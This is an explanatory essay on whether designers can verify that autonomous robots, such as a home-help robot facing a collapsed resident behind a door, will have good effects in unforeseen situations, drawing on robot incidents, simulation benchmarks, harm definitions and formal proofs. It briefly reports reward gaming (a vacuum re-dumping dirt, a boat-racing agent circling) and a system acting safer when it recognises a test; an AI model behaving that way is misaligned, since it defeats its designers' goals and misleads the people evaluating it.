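# Verifying that an autonomous robot will have good effects in situations its designers cannot predict

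## Why a robot's designers cannot foresee everything it will do

An autonomous robot has sensors and motors and chooses at least some of its actions without a person deciding each one. Driverless taxis are examples, as are the humanoid robots that several companies hope to sell to households. Engineers design and test a robot for the situations they can think of, but it will also meet others in use, and what happens then will depend on the world as much as on the robot. Anyone who says beforehand that the robot will do good therefore needs a justification that covers situations nobody has planned for.

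In a hypothetical case, a home-help robot is carrying a glass of water to an elderly resident's bedroom. The door is closed, but the robot has opened it several hundred times, so it turns the handle and starts to push. The resident has collapsed and is lying against the other side. If the robot keeps pushing, it may injure the resident further. If it gives up and returns to its charger, the resident may lie there until the next day. The designers tested how the robot handles doors, and may well have tested how it responds to falls, but none of them thought of a fall behind a door.

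Home robots are not yet at this point, though they are closer than they were. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the Californian company Figure had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. By the company's own count, they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. These figures don't measure how often a robot broke something or hurt someone. Robots are further along at opening doors. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), Xue, He and colleagues trained a humanoid to open unfamiliar doors using an ordinary colour camera. It succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert operators steering the robot by remote control.

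A robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it has sensed. Programmers can write a policy by hand, or an algorithm can produce one through practice. The door-opening policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs target joint positions fifty times a second. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects the result, which here means the hinge, the rug and the resident. A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do or cause, for instance that its hand must never press harder than a stated force.

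Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that meeting the specification gives people what they wanted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) summarizes these as the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" A robot that pinned a person to the floor while staying within its specified force limit would pass verification but fail validation.

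Definitions of "autonomous" also differ. The international standards body, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that moves itself or other things with "a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as doing intended tasks based on sensing, without human intervention. ISO (2025) kept both definitions in a draft revision. By these definitions, even a welding arm may have a little autonomy. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), an expert group from the engineers' association IEEE, use a narrower definition. They call an assembly-plant robot automated rather than autonomous, because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. With an autonomous system, a person states the goal and the system works out how to reach it. The narrower definition is more useful here because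 it separates systems by whether engineers can predict their decisions.

### The toaster and the chess program

People can trust most machines because the designers pictured what would happen inside them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses a toaster as an example. Its designer pictures a slice of bread and what a heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind. A cloth put in the slot may catch fire, because nobody pictured the toaster being used that way. Engineers design a nuclear reactor, a much more complex machine, by the same method. They imagine valves failing, computers failing and cores heating up, and they build the reactor so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe.

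IBM's programmers could not have built Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by storing a good move for every position that might come up, because there are far too many positions. Even with unlimited time, a table of moves they considered good would have produced play no better than their own, and they were not champions. Instead, the program calculated where each move was likely to lead. As a result, the programmers could not predict how it would answer a particular attack on its king, but they could be justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call a prediction about the particular move local, and a prediction about where the moves lead non-local.

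Deep Blue shows that people can have well-founded confidence in a machine without predicting each move, but it is less clear how much of this carries over to a robot. Deep Blue's programmers knew the rules completely, the whole board was always in view, no unknown kind of piece could appear during a game, and everyone agreed on what counted as winning. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, similarly observes that designers of chess programs treat the outside world as deterministic and largely known. It was also enough that Deep Blue's moves tended to lead to wins, because losing a game, as it did in the 1997 match, harmed nobody. Bostrom and Yudkowsky recognize that more general machines raise a harder problem, and they propose verifying what such a system is trying to do. Its designers would still be unable to predict its specific actions.

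Perhaps some household robots should be more like a toaster, but Leahy and colleagues point out that people need autonomous systems precisely where circumstances vary too much for anyone to program a response to each. If the designers of the home-help robot could write down the right act for every arrangement of furniture, laundry, pets and people, they would not need a robot that chooses. Customers pay for the robot's ability to choose, which is most valuable in situations the designers did not plan for.

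Designers are even less able to foresee what a learned policy will do. Schiaffonati explains that a designer who uses machine learning picks a family of possible models, and an algorithm then builds the actual model from data, so the designer loses control of its details. Xue and colleagues trained a "teacher" policy that received exact data about the door from the simulator, then trained a camera-only "student" to copy it, then let the student practise by itself. The student began adjusting its position to keep the objects it was handling in view, which the teacher had never done. This unexpected behaviour was useful, but nothing in the method guarantees that other unexpected behaviours will be.

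Designers can set limits on a robot's behavior even when they cannot predict its particular acts. If they fit a motor too weak to break a bone, no act of the robot, foreseen or not, will exceed the motor's strength. Such limits are valuable, and some robots may need little else. But they do not settle what the robot should do at the bedroom door, where even a slow, gentle push can hurt a person with a broken hip, and walking away can hurt them more.

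### Four kinds of unforeseen situation

Designers also cannot list every situation the robot will face, as Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They give five reasons. People will invent new things after the robot ships. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money. Owners take robots to places the developers never considered. Events combine in more ways than any testing tool can analyse. Attackers look for whatever the developers missed.

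The methods that might restore confidence in the robot depend more on what its designers didn't know than on why they didn't know it. On that basis, unforeseen situations fall into roughly four kinds: known events whose frequency is unknown, new combinations of familiar events, things missing from the designers' model, and situations that the robot's own presence creates. An attacker can exploit any of them.

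Sometimes designers know that an event can happen but have no good idea how often, which looks like the mildest case. Schiaffonati uses the term "severe uncertainty" for incomplete knowledge that is hard to express even as a probability. In robotics, she traces it to the complexity of the machine and to its interaction with an environment that nobody knows beforehand. In her example, a team of robots enters a building after a gas leak to map it and locate victims. The robots can be configured either to communicate over long distances but move slowly, or to move fast but stay close together. Which is better presumably depends on the state of the building. The rescuers are familiar with everything involved except the odds, and no existing method lets them choose a configuration before they send the robots in.

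Designers use the odds of an event to decide where to focus their effort. Marron and colleagues describe developers who leave out unlikely events partly because they count on people nearby to help. That is reasonable in a hospital corridor but risky in the home of somebody who lives alone.

Designers cannot foresee every new combination of familiar events because there are too many. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a room, such as whether the door is shut, whether the floor is wet and whether anyone is inside, allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Forty allow 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, and a simulator running one combination every second would need some 35,000 years to get through them. Engineers instead assume that most facts do not interact, so that a robot that can handle wet floors and can handle closed doors will handle both at once. This assumption is usually right, but it fails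 for the resident who has collapsed behind a closed door. The robot should get help, but its standard response to a closed door is to push it, which would make the resident's injuries worse.

A possible real case occurred in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless-taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and a widely shared clip showed one trying to pass a police traffic break (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Designers of driverless cars are familiar with freeways, road works and police cars, but it is harder to foresee what a car will do when it meets them together at speed. The example is imperfect because the work-zone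 incidents recurred, and by the later ones the engineers knew about the problem but had not yet fixed it.

Things missing from the designers' model pose an added problem because nobody can assign them even an inaccurate probability. Marron and colleagues call an object or event unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of that sort of thing, or has one but cannot match it at the time to what is in front of it. They call the underlying condition, in which a system meets objects it has no way to interpret, an "ontological deficit."

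The best-documented case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car struck her at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. According to US accident investigators at the NTSB, the car's automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never correctly predicted her path. The system registered that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. The design relied on the human operator to take over at that point, but the operator had been looking down towards a phone.

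Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' explanation that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." This omission was one of several causes. The NTSB also faulted Uber's supervision of its operators and its decision to reduce the number of people in the car from two to one. Still, the omission shows that designers can fail to foresee even ordinary situations. When the city counted traffic along that stretch for a day in June 2018, it recorded 66 pedestrians on a road without a sidewalk, although a nearby musical event probably increased the number.

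The last kind of unforeseen situation is one that the robot's own presence creates. Leahy and colleagues briefly mention cases where an autonomous system changes its environment when they discuss "unknown unknowns". One occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's engineers had planned for dark signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops, occasionally requesting a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. A test with one car and one dark signal would not have revealed this problem, because it arose from many cars sending requests at once.

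The same thing can happen on a small scale at home. A resident might start leaning on the robot for balance as it passes, or stop wearing an alarm pendant because the robot is always around. No recording made before the robot arrived could contain either habit.

The four kinds overlap. The San Francisco blackout was also a new combination, and the kind to which the bedroom door case belongs can change with what the robot's designers had in their simulator. Xue and colleagues, who trained a real door-opening robot, write that they varied "all conceivable aspects of the physical properties of the doors". They list the dimensions, the position and resistance of the handle, and the damping of the hinge, along with surface textures and 5,233 lighting backdrops. Everything on the list concerns the door, its appearance or the camera. They counted a trial as a success when the robot had passed through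 and reached a point one metre beyond the frame. These choices are reasonable for research on opening doors, but other designers might conceive of other things to vary. A policy trained to push through doors of many different stiffnesses might well respond to a body on the far side as it would to a stiff hinge.

A robot may still do well in a situation its designers did not foresee. Marron and colleagues reproduce a television picture from Japan in 2011 in which motorists meet a tsunami wave on the road, turn round and drive away. Probably few of them had rehearsed this. The researchers believe that general rules, such as slowing down when events make no sense, could give robots some of the same ability. If they are right, designers would have a reason to be confident in a robot even in situations they had not foreseen.

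### How far simulation extends foresight

Running a robot in a simulated world first is a powerful way for designers to predict what it will do. But in 2022 Schiaffonati considered it "almost impossible" to predict what will happen in new settings without experimenting in them. Results from late 2026 are more mixed.

Simulation can predict how well a fixed-base robot arm will perform rather accurately. *RESET* (2026) tested control programs built in simulation on four real robots. Two fixed-base robots succeeded in 91% and 95% of real trials, compared with 97% and 96% in simulation. A humanoid succeeded in 33% of real trials across its four tasks, compared with 84% in simulation. The researchers also used the first camera frame of each real trial to rebuild its exact layout in the simulator, then ran the program again. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials for one fixed-base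 robot, and in 90% for another that had not been used to build the simulator.

In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Where paired trials disagreed, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The researchers attribute the low real scores on the bin tasks largely to the mundane fact that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily.

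Even the good results address a narrower question than the one about the bedroom door. Rebuilding a layout from a camera frame shows that a simulator can often predict the outcome of a given situation, but someone still has to supply the situation.

### What a proof about a robot looks like

Testing and simulation both work through situations one at a time. A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of them at once, including members of the class that nobody has ever pictured, and this makes it the most attractive answer to the problem of foresight. Russell and colleagues give the form that any verification theorem about such a system takes:

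If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

The engineers choose the statements that φ (phi) and ψ (psi) stand for. For the home-help robot, φ might state that the door swings on a hinge, that nobody is within reach of its swing, and that the force sensor in the hand reads correctly. The requirement ψ might state that the door ends up open and that the hand never presses harder than a set limit. If the engineers can prove the theorem, it holds for every door weight, angle and speed that φ allows, so they need not test each one. Ordinary software is easier to verify this way because its correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot's designer knows its environment "at best partially", as Russell and colleagues put it.

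A robot with such a proof can still fail to do good if the assumption φ is false in the real world or the requirement ψ is badly chosen. At the bedroom door, φ is false because somebody is within reach of the door's swing, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. The requirement ψ mentions a door and a force but has no clause about the resident.

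## What counts as a good effect, and whether it can be specified

Before the designers can write the missing clause about the resident, they have to decide what they want the robot to do for them. Requiring the robot to "be good" is too vague, because that can mean following rules of conduct, avoiding harm, doing more good than harm, or intending well. A robot can meet one of these standards and fail another.

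### Four meanings of "good"

A rule of conduct states what the robot must do when a particular thing happens. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives several for a prototype home-care robot. One requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, but forbids it to call during that time if the person does not assent. The exception protects people's freedom to refuse help, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule stopped the robot from calling help for the people who needed it most. A checking program found the mistake, and the researchers limited the exception to people who are able to respond.

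Even the corrected rule doesn't help the resident behind the bedroom door. It applies only when the robot detects a person on the floor, and the door prevents it from detecting the resident. The robot could stand in the corridor all night without breaking the rule.

"Avoids harm" sounds closer to what the designers want, but it needs something to compare the robot's act with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. They then replace "without it" with a default action, which somebody has to choose. If U measures how well off the person is, then:

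expected harm = the average of max(0, U under the default action − U under the robot's action)

The maximum prevents cases where the person gained from offsetting cases where they lost.

If the default action is to do nothing, standing still never counts as harmful, however long the resident lies there, because the formula compares standing still with itself. If the default is what a competent human carer would do, such as calling through the door and fetching help when nobody answers, standing still may count as very harmful. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. Home help has no standard as settled as that, but the competent carer seems the better comparison, since people would buy the robot to do some of a carer's work.

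Doing more good than harm overall is different from avoiding harm. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The milder treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The harsher one cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive, so a system that counts only survivors has no reason to prefer the milder treatment. But the milder treatment saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody, while the harsher one saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived.

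Ignoring this difference can cause avoidable harm. Using a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. Similarly, a home-help robot that always pushed firmly on doors might do more good than harm over a year because it delivered every drink and pill on time, even if it broke one resident's hip.

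They also prove a result about unforeseen situations. Suppose designers train a system to maximize a score that depends only on what happened, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes that would make the highest-scoring policy do needless harm, even after retraining. Harm is needless here if another action would have served the person at least as well with less expected harm. The theorem doesn't show that robots will meet such changes often.

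"Intends well" can simply mean that the robot chooses actions because it predicts they will help people. A robot that pushes a door open to bring water to a thirsty resident intends well in this sense, but it may injure the resident if they have fallen behind the door. It is also unclear whose idea of helping the robot should use. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between doing what a person instructs, what they intend, and what is good for them. If the resident had asked for water before falling, following the instruction literally would mean pushing the door, but getting help would be better for the resident.

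Only two of the four meanings, avoiding harm and doing more good than harm, are about effects. Rules and intentions matter here as ways of getting good effects, and the example of the robot at the door shows that neither is enough.

### Movements and consequences

Designers can specify the robot's movements or their effects. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's terms, "the hand never presses harder than a set limit" is a local specification, and "the resident comes to no harm" is a non-local one. Engineers can check the hand's force by examining the robot, but to check the resident's safety they also need to know about the resident.

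Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a machine acting safely across many domains needs a non-local specification, one that refers to the consequences of its actions. They compare this to the millions of different things people do to get food, which no short description of movements covers because what they have in common is the result. Likewise, there may be no simple way to describe good behaviour in terms of movements for a robot working in thousands of settings, including some that no human has yet encountered. Pushing the bedroom door, for example, was the right movement several hundred times and then the wrong one. So the designers must ask for something like an action X "such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans".

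According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, designers can build this property only into a system that predicts the consequences of its actions. A toaster cannot have the property because it cannot predict what will happen when it heats up. The humanoid's door-opening policy would probably not qualify either, since it has no explicit step that predicts what will happen to anyone nearby.

This argument is strong for a general household robot and weaker for a machine with one job. If a robot only opens doors, its designers can predict the effects themselves and use those predictions to set local limits, such as a slow swing and a weak motor. As with the toaster, this method fails in situations whose consequences the designers did not predict.

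A robot that predicts consequences has a related weakness, because it relies on its own model of the world. If the model includes a door's hinges and latch but not the resident lying behind the door, the robot will predict that pushing it is harmless. The robot will then push the door, which meets the specification according to its predictions, and injure the resident. A non-local specification therefore controls the real consequences only as far as the robot's predictions are accurate.

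### Why nobody can prove that a specification is right

If an engineer requires a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its dirt container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. Russell and colleagues, who take this example from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, point out that the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Such mistakes also occur in practice. Gabriel mentions a program that researchers trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles indefinitely and scored highly without ever finishing the race.

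Requiring a clean floor is an improvement, but a robot could achieve it by blocking the doorway so that nobody walks in. The engineer could add a clause about access, but somebody might then find another gap. Russell and colleagues explain why engineers cannot straightforwardly prove that no gaps remain. A proof connects one formal statement to another. The engineers have a formal requirement, ψ, but to prove that meeting it is beneficial, they would also need a separate formal definition of "beneficial", which they don't have. If they wrote one, people would still have to ask whether it matched what they meant by "beneficial", and no proof can settle that.

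Although this argument rules out proving that the specification is right, engineers can still find errors in it. Calinescu and colleagues' checking program compared the fall rule with a stated purpose of the robot, which included getting help for an unresponsive person on the floor. A second method found that the fall rule conflicted with another rule, which required an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a person had just fallen and refused help when the alarm went off, the fall rule could forbid that call. To fix this, the researchers shortened the ban on calling to one minute. However, these methods can compare a rule only with what somebody has written down.

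Engineers can also prove something worthwhile without defining everything that "beneficial" covers. They can take a part that nearly everybody agrees on, such as not hitting people, and prove that the robot satisfies it under stated assumptions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider designing a robot arm that avoids crushing stray humans a new programming challenge, but no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa.

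This is a good reply, and the main question is how much such partial specifications leave out. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives nine rules for a humanoid that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. The rules cover matters such as encouraging a patient who has done too few exercises, but they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control program. This division is sensible, but proving that the robot follows the nine rules would not show that it responds well to a medical emergency.

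Even simple rules need exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a healthcare robot that must open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot must refuse and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it must open them. Calinescu and colleagues consider how to decide when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient an open problem, and they cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

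A robot can satisfy any number of prohibitions by standing still, so to make it help a resident, the designers need to add duties with deadlines. Engineers can check these duties formally too. Calinescu and colleagues consider a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence of events in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and more than four minutes passed before it called for help. The engineers would have to change the design.

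For the home-help robot, a useful duty might be to call out before opening a bedroom door and to alert a person if nobody answers within two minutes. This rule would cause some false alarms, since residents sleep and take out their hearing aids. But it would help a resident who has collapsed, even if its designers never thought of a fall behind a door, because silence triggers the rule, whatever the cause. A partial specification can therefore cover some unforeseen situations if its trigger is general enough.

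### How far ahead effects count

To judge the robot by its consequences, the designers also have to decide how far ahead to look. Within a minute, fetching water saves the resident a walk. Over several months, a resident who no longer walks to the kitchen may lose strength. Over decades, home robots may change how families look after older relatives.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that if every consequence counts, however distant, people have almost no idea which acts are right. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's example of a bandit who spares a pregnant woman in what is now southern Germany, a century before the birth of Jesus. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the problem extends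 beyond consequentialism, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

Greaves uses a more ordinary example. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, and the effects that child and all its descendants have on the world are likely to matter far more than the help the old lady received. A robot that holds up a visitor in the hallway could have similar effects.

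Greaves points out that these effects tend not to fade with time, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act tends to grow with each generation. Greaves also uses the mathematics of random walks to show why the good and bad effects can't be expected to cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows in proportion to the square root of n. For a million effects, it averages about 800. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another over the whole of history.

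Shiller defends a version of the claim that effects fade. If genuinely random events are common, they may change history so much that an early act hardly affects the odds of any broad outcome, just as shuffling a pack of cards makes it irrelevant which card was on top. On this view, sparing the woman may have barely changed the chance that someone like Hitler would appear. Shiller leaves open whether the world contains such random events.

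Another reply, listed in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, is to stop counting effects once somebody else's voluntary choice intervenes. This excludes too much. If a robot handed car keys to a drunk visitor who then crashed, the crash would not count as one of the robot's effects, because the visitor chose to drive.

The better reply is to judge acts by their expected effects, weighting each possible consequence by its probability on the evidence available at the time. For every story in which pushing a door leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving it shut does. These possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected values of the two acts, so the comparison depends on the foreseeable effects.

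Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, the idea that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The general form of this principle contradicts itself. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red might be one half (red or not red) or one in however many colours there are. Greaves accepts this but defends a restricted principle for cases where the stories come in matched pairs. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) instead defends the principle by arguing that people would have to give up practical rationality altogether without it. The reply seems sufficient for a robot deciding whether to push a door.

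The designers still have to settle what "on the evidence" means. Greaves distinguishes the probabilities an agent assigns from those its evidence supports. A robot whose model has no people behind doors will assign no probability to injuring one, so it will rate pushing the door highly. But if nobody has answered and a door that usually swings freely is hard to push, the evidence supports a higher probability of injury than the robot assigns. The probabilities supported by the evidence are the better standard, because otherwise designers could make a robot "good" by keeping its model of the world simple.

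Expected effects give less guidance when there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and gives the example of donating bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving the children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Selling a million home robots may be similar. The robots might let people live at home for longer, or they might lead relatives to visit less. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

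Philosophers have not settled what to do in such cases. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the rest, which in practice favours near-term effects. They acknowledge that their method can rank options in a circle, but argue that people who use it need not lose out as a result. A workable rule for a robot's designers is to count effects as far into the future as the evidence favours one option over another. That might be hours or weeks for a decision about a door, and years for a decision to put robots in a million homes.

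### Choosing values and encoding them

Designers might hope to avoid listing effects by giving the robot human values to apply in situations nobody had foreseen. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes four challenges to doing this for robots that go on learning new skills after release. Somebody has to choose the values, and involving everyone is impractical. A few values leave a lot to interpretation, while many may conflict. People's values also change over time. Finally, values come with background assumptions and exceptions that engineers may be unable to encode or teach in full.

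They conclude that full alignment with human values is impossible, and that designers should instead ask when misalignment is acceptable. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the shortfall will be large. Human carers don't fully share their clients' values either. Almost everybody agrees that a collapsed resident should get help, but people disagree about whether to call an ambulance for someone who is conscious and refuses one. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim of following some plausible scheme of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from a maximalist aim of finding the best scheme for a whole society. The four challenges are much more serious for the maximalist aim.

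If engineers could build a robot that always did what its specification required, most of the encoding problem would disappear. But people would still often discover an exception to a rule only when a case came up, as with the fall rule that forbade helping unconscious people.

People would still have to choose the robot's values and decide who makes that choice. Letting the robot learn values by watching people would not remove these decisions. Gabriel points out that somebody would still have to decide whose behaviour the robot should learn from, and that what people do can differ from what they ought to do. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also denies that alignment is merely a technical problem.

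Perfect engineering would partly solve the problem of changing values. A robot could update its behaviour as soon as its owners' values changed, but someone would still have to decide which changes it should follow. For example, a resident might insist at seventy on never going to hospital, then at eighty, with dementia, ask to be taken there. The robot's engineers have no special authority to decide which wish it should respect.

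## Whether inspecting the robot can guarantee good effects

Suppose the designers have settled on a specification, including a duty to call out before opening a bedroom door. They would like to find out before release whether the robot will have good effects, and the obvious way is to inspect it. Inspection means examining the robot itself, including its code, its hardware and any learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), and watching how it behaves in chosen tests. A short argument suggests that this can never be enough:

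1. A robot's effects depend on the robot and its environment together.
2. Nobody can list all the environments the robot will meet.
3. Inspection examines only the robot and a sample of environments.
4. So inspection alone cannot guarantee that the robot's effects will be good.

A robot's effects depend on its environment. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot policy that puts alphabet soup in a basket when someone tells it to. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor, although nothing about the robot had changed. Inspectors can measure the few useful properties that belong to the robot alone, such as the greatest force its motors can produce, but whether the resident gets help depends on where the resident is.

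Also, nobody can list the environments, because people, pets and furniture combine in too many ways and the designers' model leaves out some of what matters. But the inspectors might not need such a list if they could list everything the robot can sense.

### Testing every input

A robot responds only to what it senses, and its sensors can produce only a finite number of readings. In principle, inspectors could test the robot on every possible reading instead of in different environments.

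A modest greyscale camera has a million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so it can produce roughly 10 to the power of 2.4 million different images. A computer that had tested a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

Nearly all of these images are static that no camera in a home will record, so far fewer images need checking. But nobody knows how to list only the images that a camera in a home will record. A robot also acts on sequences of images, along with sounds and forces, and each of these multiplies the number of cases.

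Even inspectors who had tested the robot on every possible image could not tell whether its actions would have good effects. They would know what the robot does when it sees the closed bedroom door, but not what happens to the resident, because the door looks the same whether or not the resident is lying behind it.

In practice, inspectors test a sample of the robot's behaviour, which can help them estimate how often it does well but can't guarantee that it always will. Test results are even weaker evidence about untested behaviour if the robot can recognise a test. The research institute MIRI pointed out in 2014 that such a system might choose actions that make it look safer than it is.

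### How a proof covers cases nobody has listed

The claim that inspection examines only a sample of environments is more doubtful. Mathematicians prove facts about all whole numbers without checking each one, and engineers can prove facts about all of a program's inputs in the same way.

Sorting programs are a good example. TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Python and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of devices use it. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It also records the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge. The programmers reserved only a little memory for this record because they intended each run to be longer than the next two put together. If that condition holds, the lengths grow so quickly from the last entry to the first that a few dozen entries are enough for an enormous list.

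To prove that such a condition always holds, engineers show that it holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves it. The proof then covers lists of every length and order, including lists that nobody has made.

De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) attempted this proof for Java's version of TimSort in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* and found that one step did not preserve the condition. If the runs have lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20 to make 45. It then checks only the last three runs, which meet the condition, and stops, even though 120 is now less than 80 plus 45. The researchers used this flaw to construct a list of 67,108,864 items that crashed the routine. Java's developers had already tried to fix the same flaw after an earlier bug report, and years of use on a vast number of machines had not revealed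 that the fix was inadequate.

The researchers then proved that a corrected version finishes without crashing on any input, but they did not prove that it puts the list in order. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues fully verified a different sorting routine, one of the fastest in general use, in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*.

Engineers have extended the method to programs much more complicated than a sorting routine. A kernel is the core of an operating system, with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code of their kernel always follows its specification. Their top layer was an abstract description of what should happen after each request or interruption, the next was a more detailed description, and the lowest was the code itself. They proved that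 each layer does only what the layer above it allows. They wrote that this let them predict "precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation".

The proof ran to 200,000 lines, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Such work has since become much quicker. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel that was not designed with proof in mind. This took them 102 days, including the time to invent the proof framework, and they found 11 bugs in the kernel.

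One of their theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a specified set of error messages. This holds however the processor's cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails partway through and the system restarts. The proof also guarantees that the kernel will remain intact whatever program a user runs in a restricted mode, including programs nobody has written yet.

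So if inspection includes proof, it can cover far more than a sample of situations. Anyone who defends the argument against inspection has to explain why the same method would not work for a robot in a home.

### What a kernel has and a home lacks

The kernel proofs depend on a fixed model of the machine and an exact specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of RISC-V processors, which defines what every instruction does, and added their own model of the memory and devices. The combined model includes everything that can happen to the kernel, such as a keystroke, a power cut or a request from an unfamiliar program. It also covers programs that nobody has written yet, because they must consist of instructions that the processor's designers have already defined.

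A sorting routine can be specified exactly because the result people want is inside the computer. The routine has done its job if it returns the same items with none smaller than the one before it. A robot's computer outputs motor commands, but the result people want is outside the computer, such as a resident getting a glass of water or, if necessary, an ambulance.

The resident's home has no published specification, so a proof about how the robot moves has to rely on a model that engineers write, and it holds only in homes that fit that model. If the model leaves out people lying behind doors, the proof does not cover a resident who is lying behind one.

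Models of computers can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the older kernel's proof assumes, including that some hand-written low-level code is correct, the hardware works as its model predicts, and no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. It says that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check them by other means.

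A kernel and a home therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large. A manufacturer can check a chip design against its manual and then make millions of nearly identical chips, whereas every home is different and most change every day.

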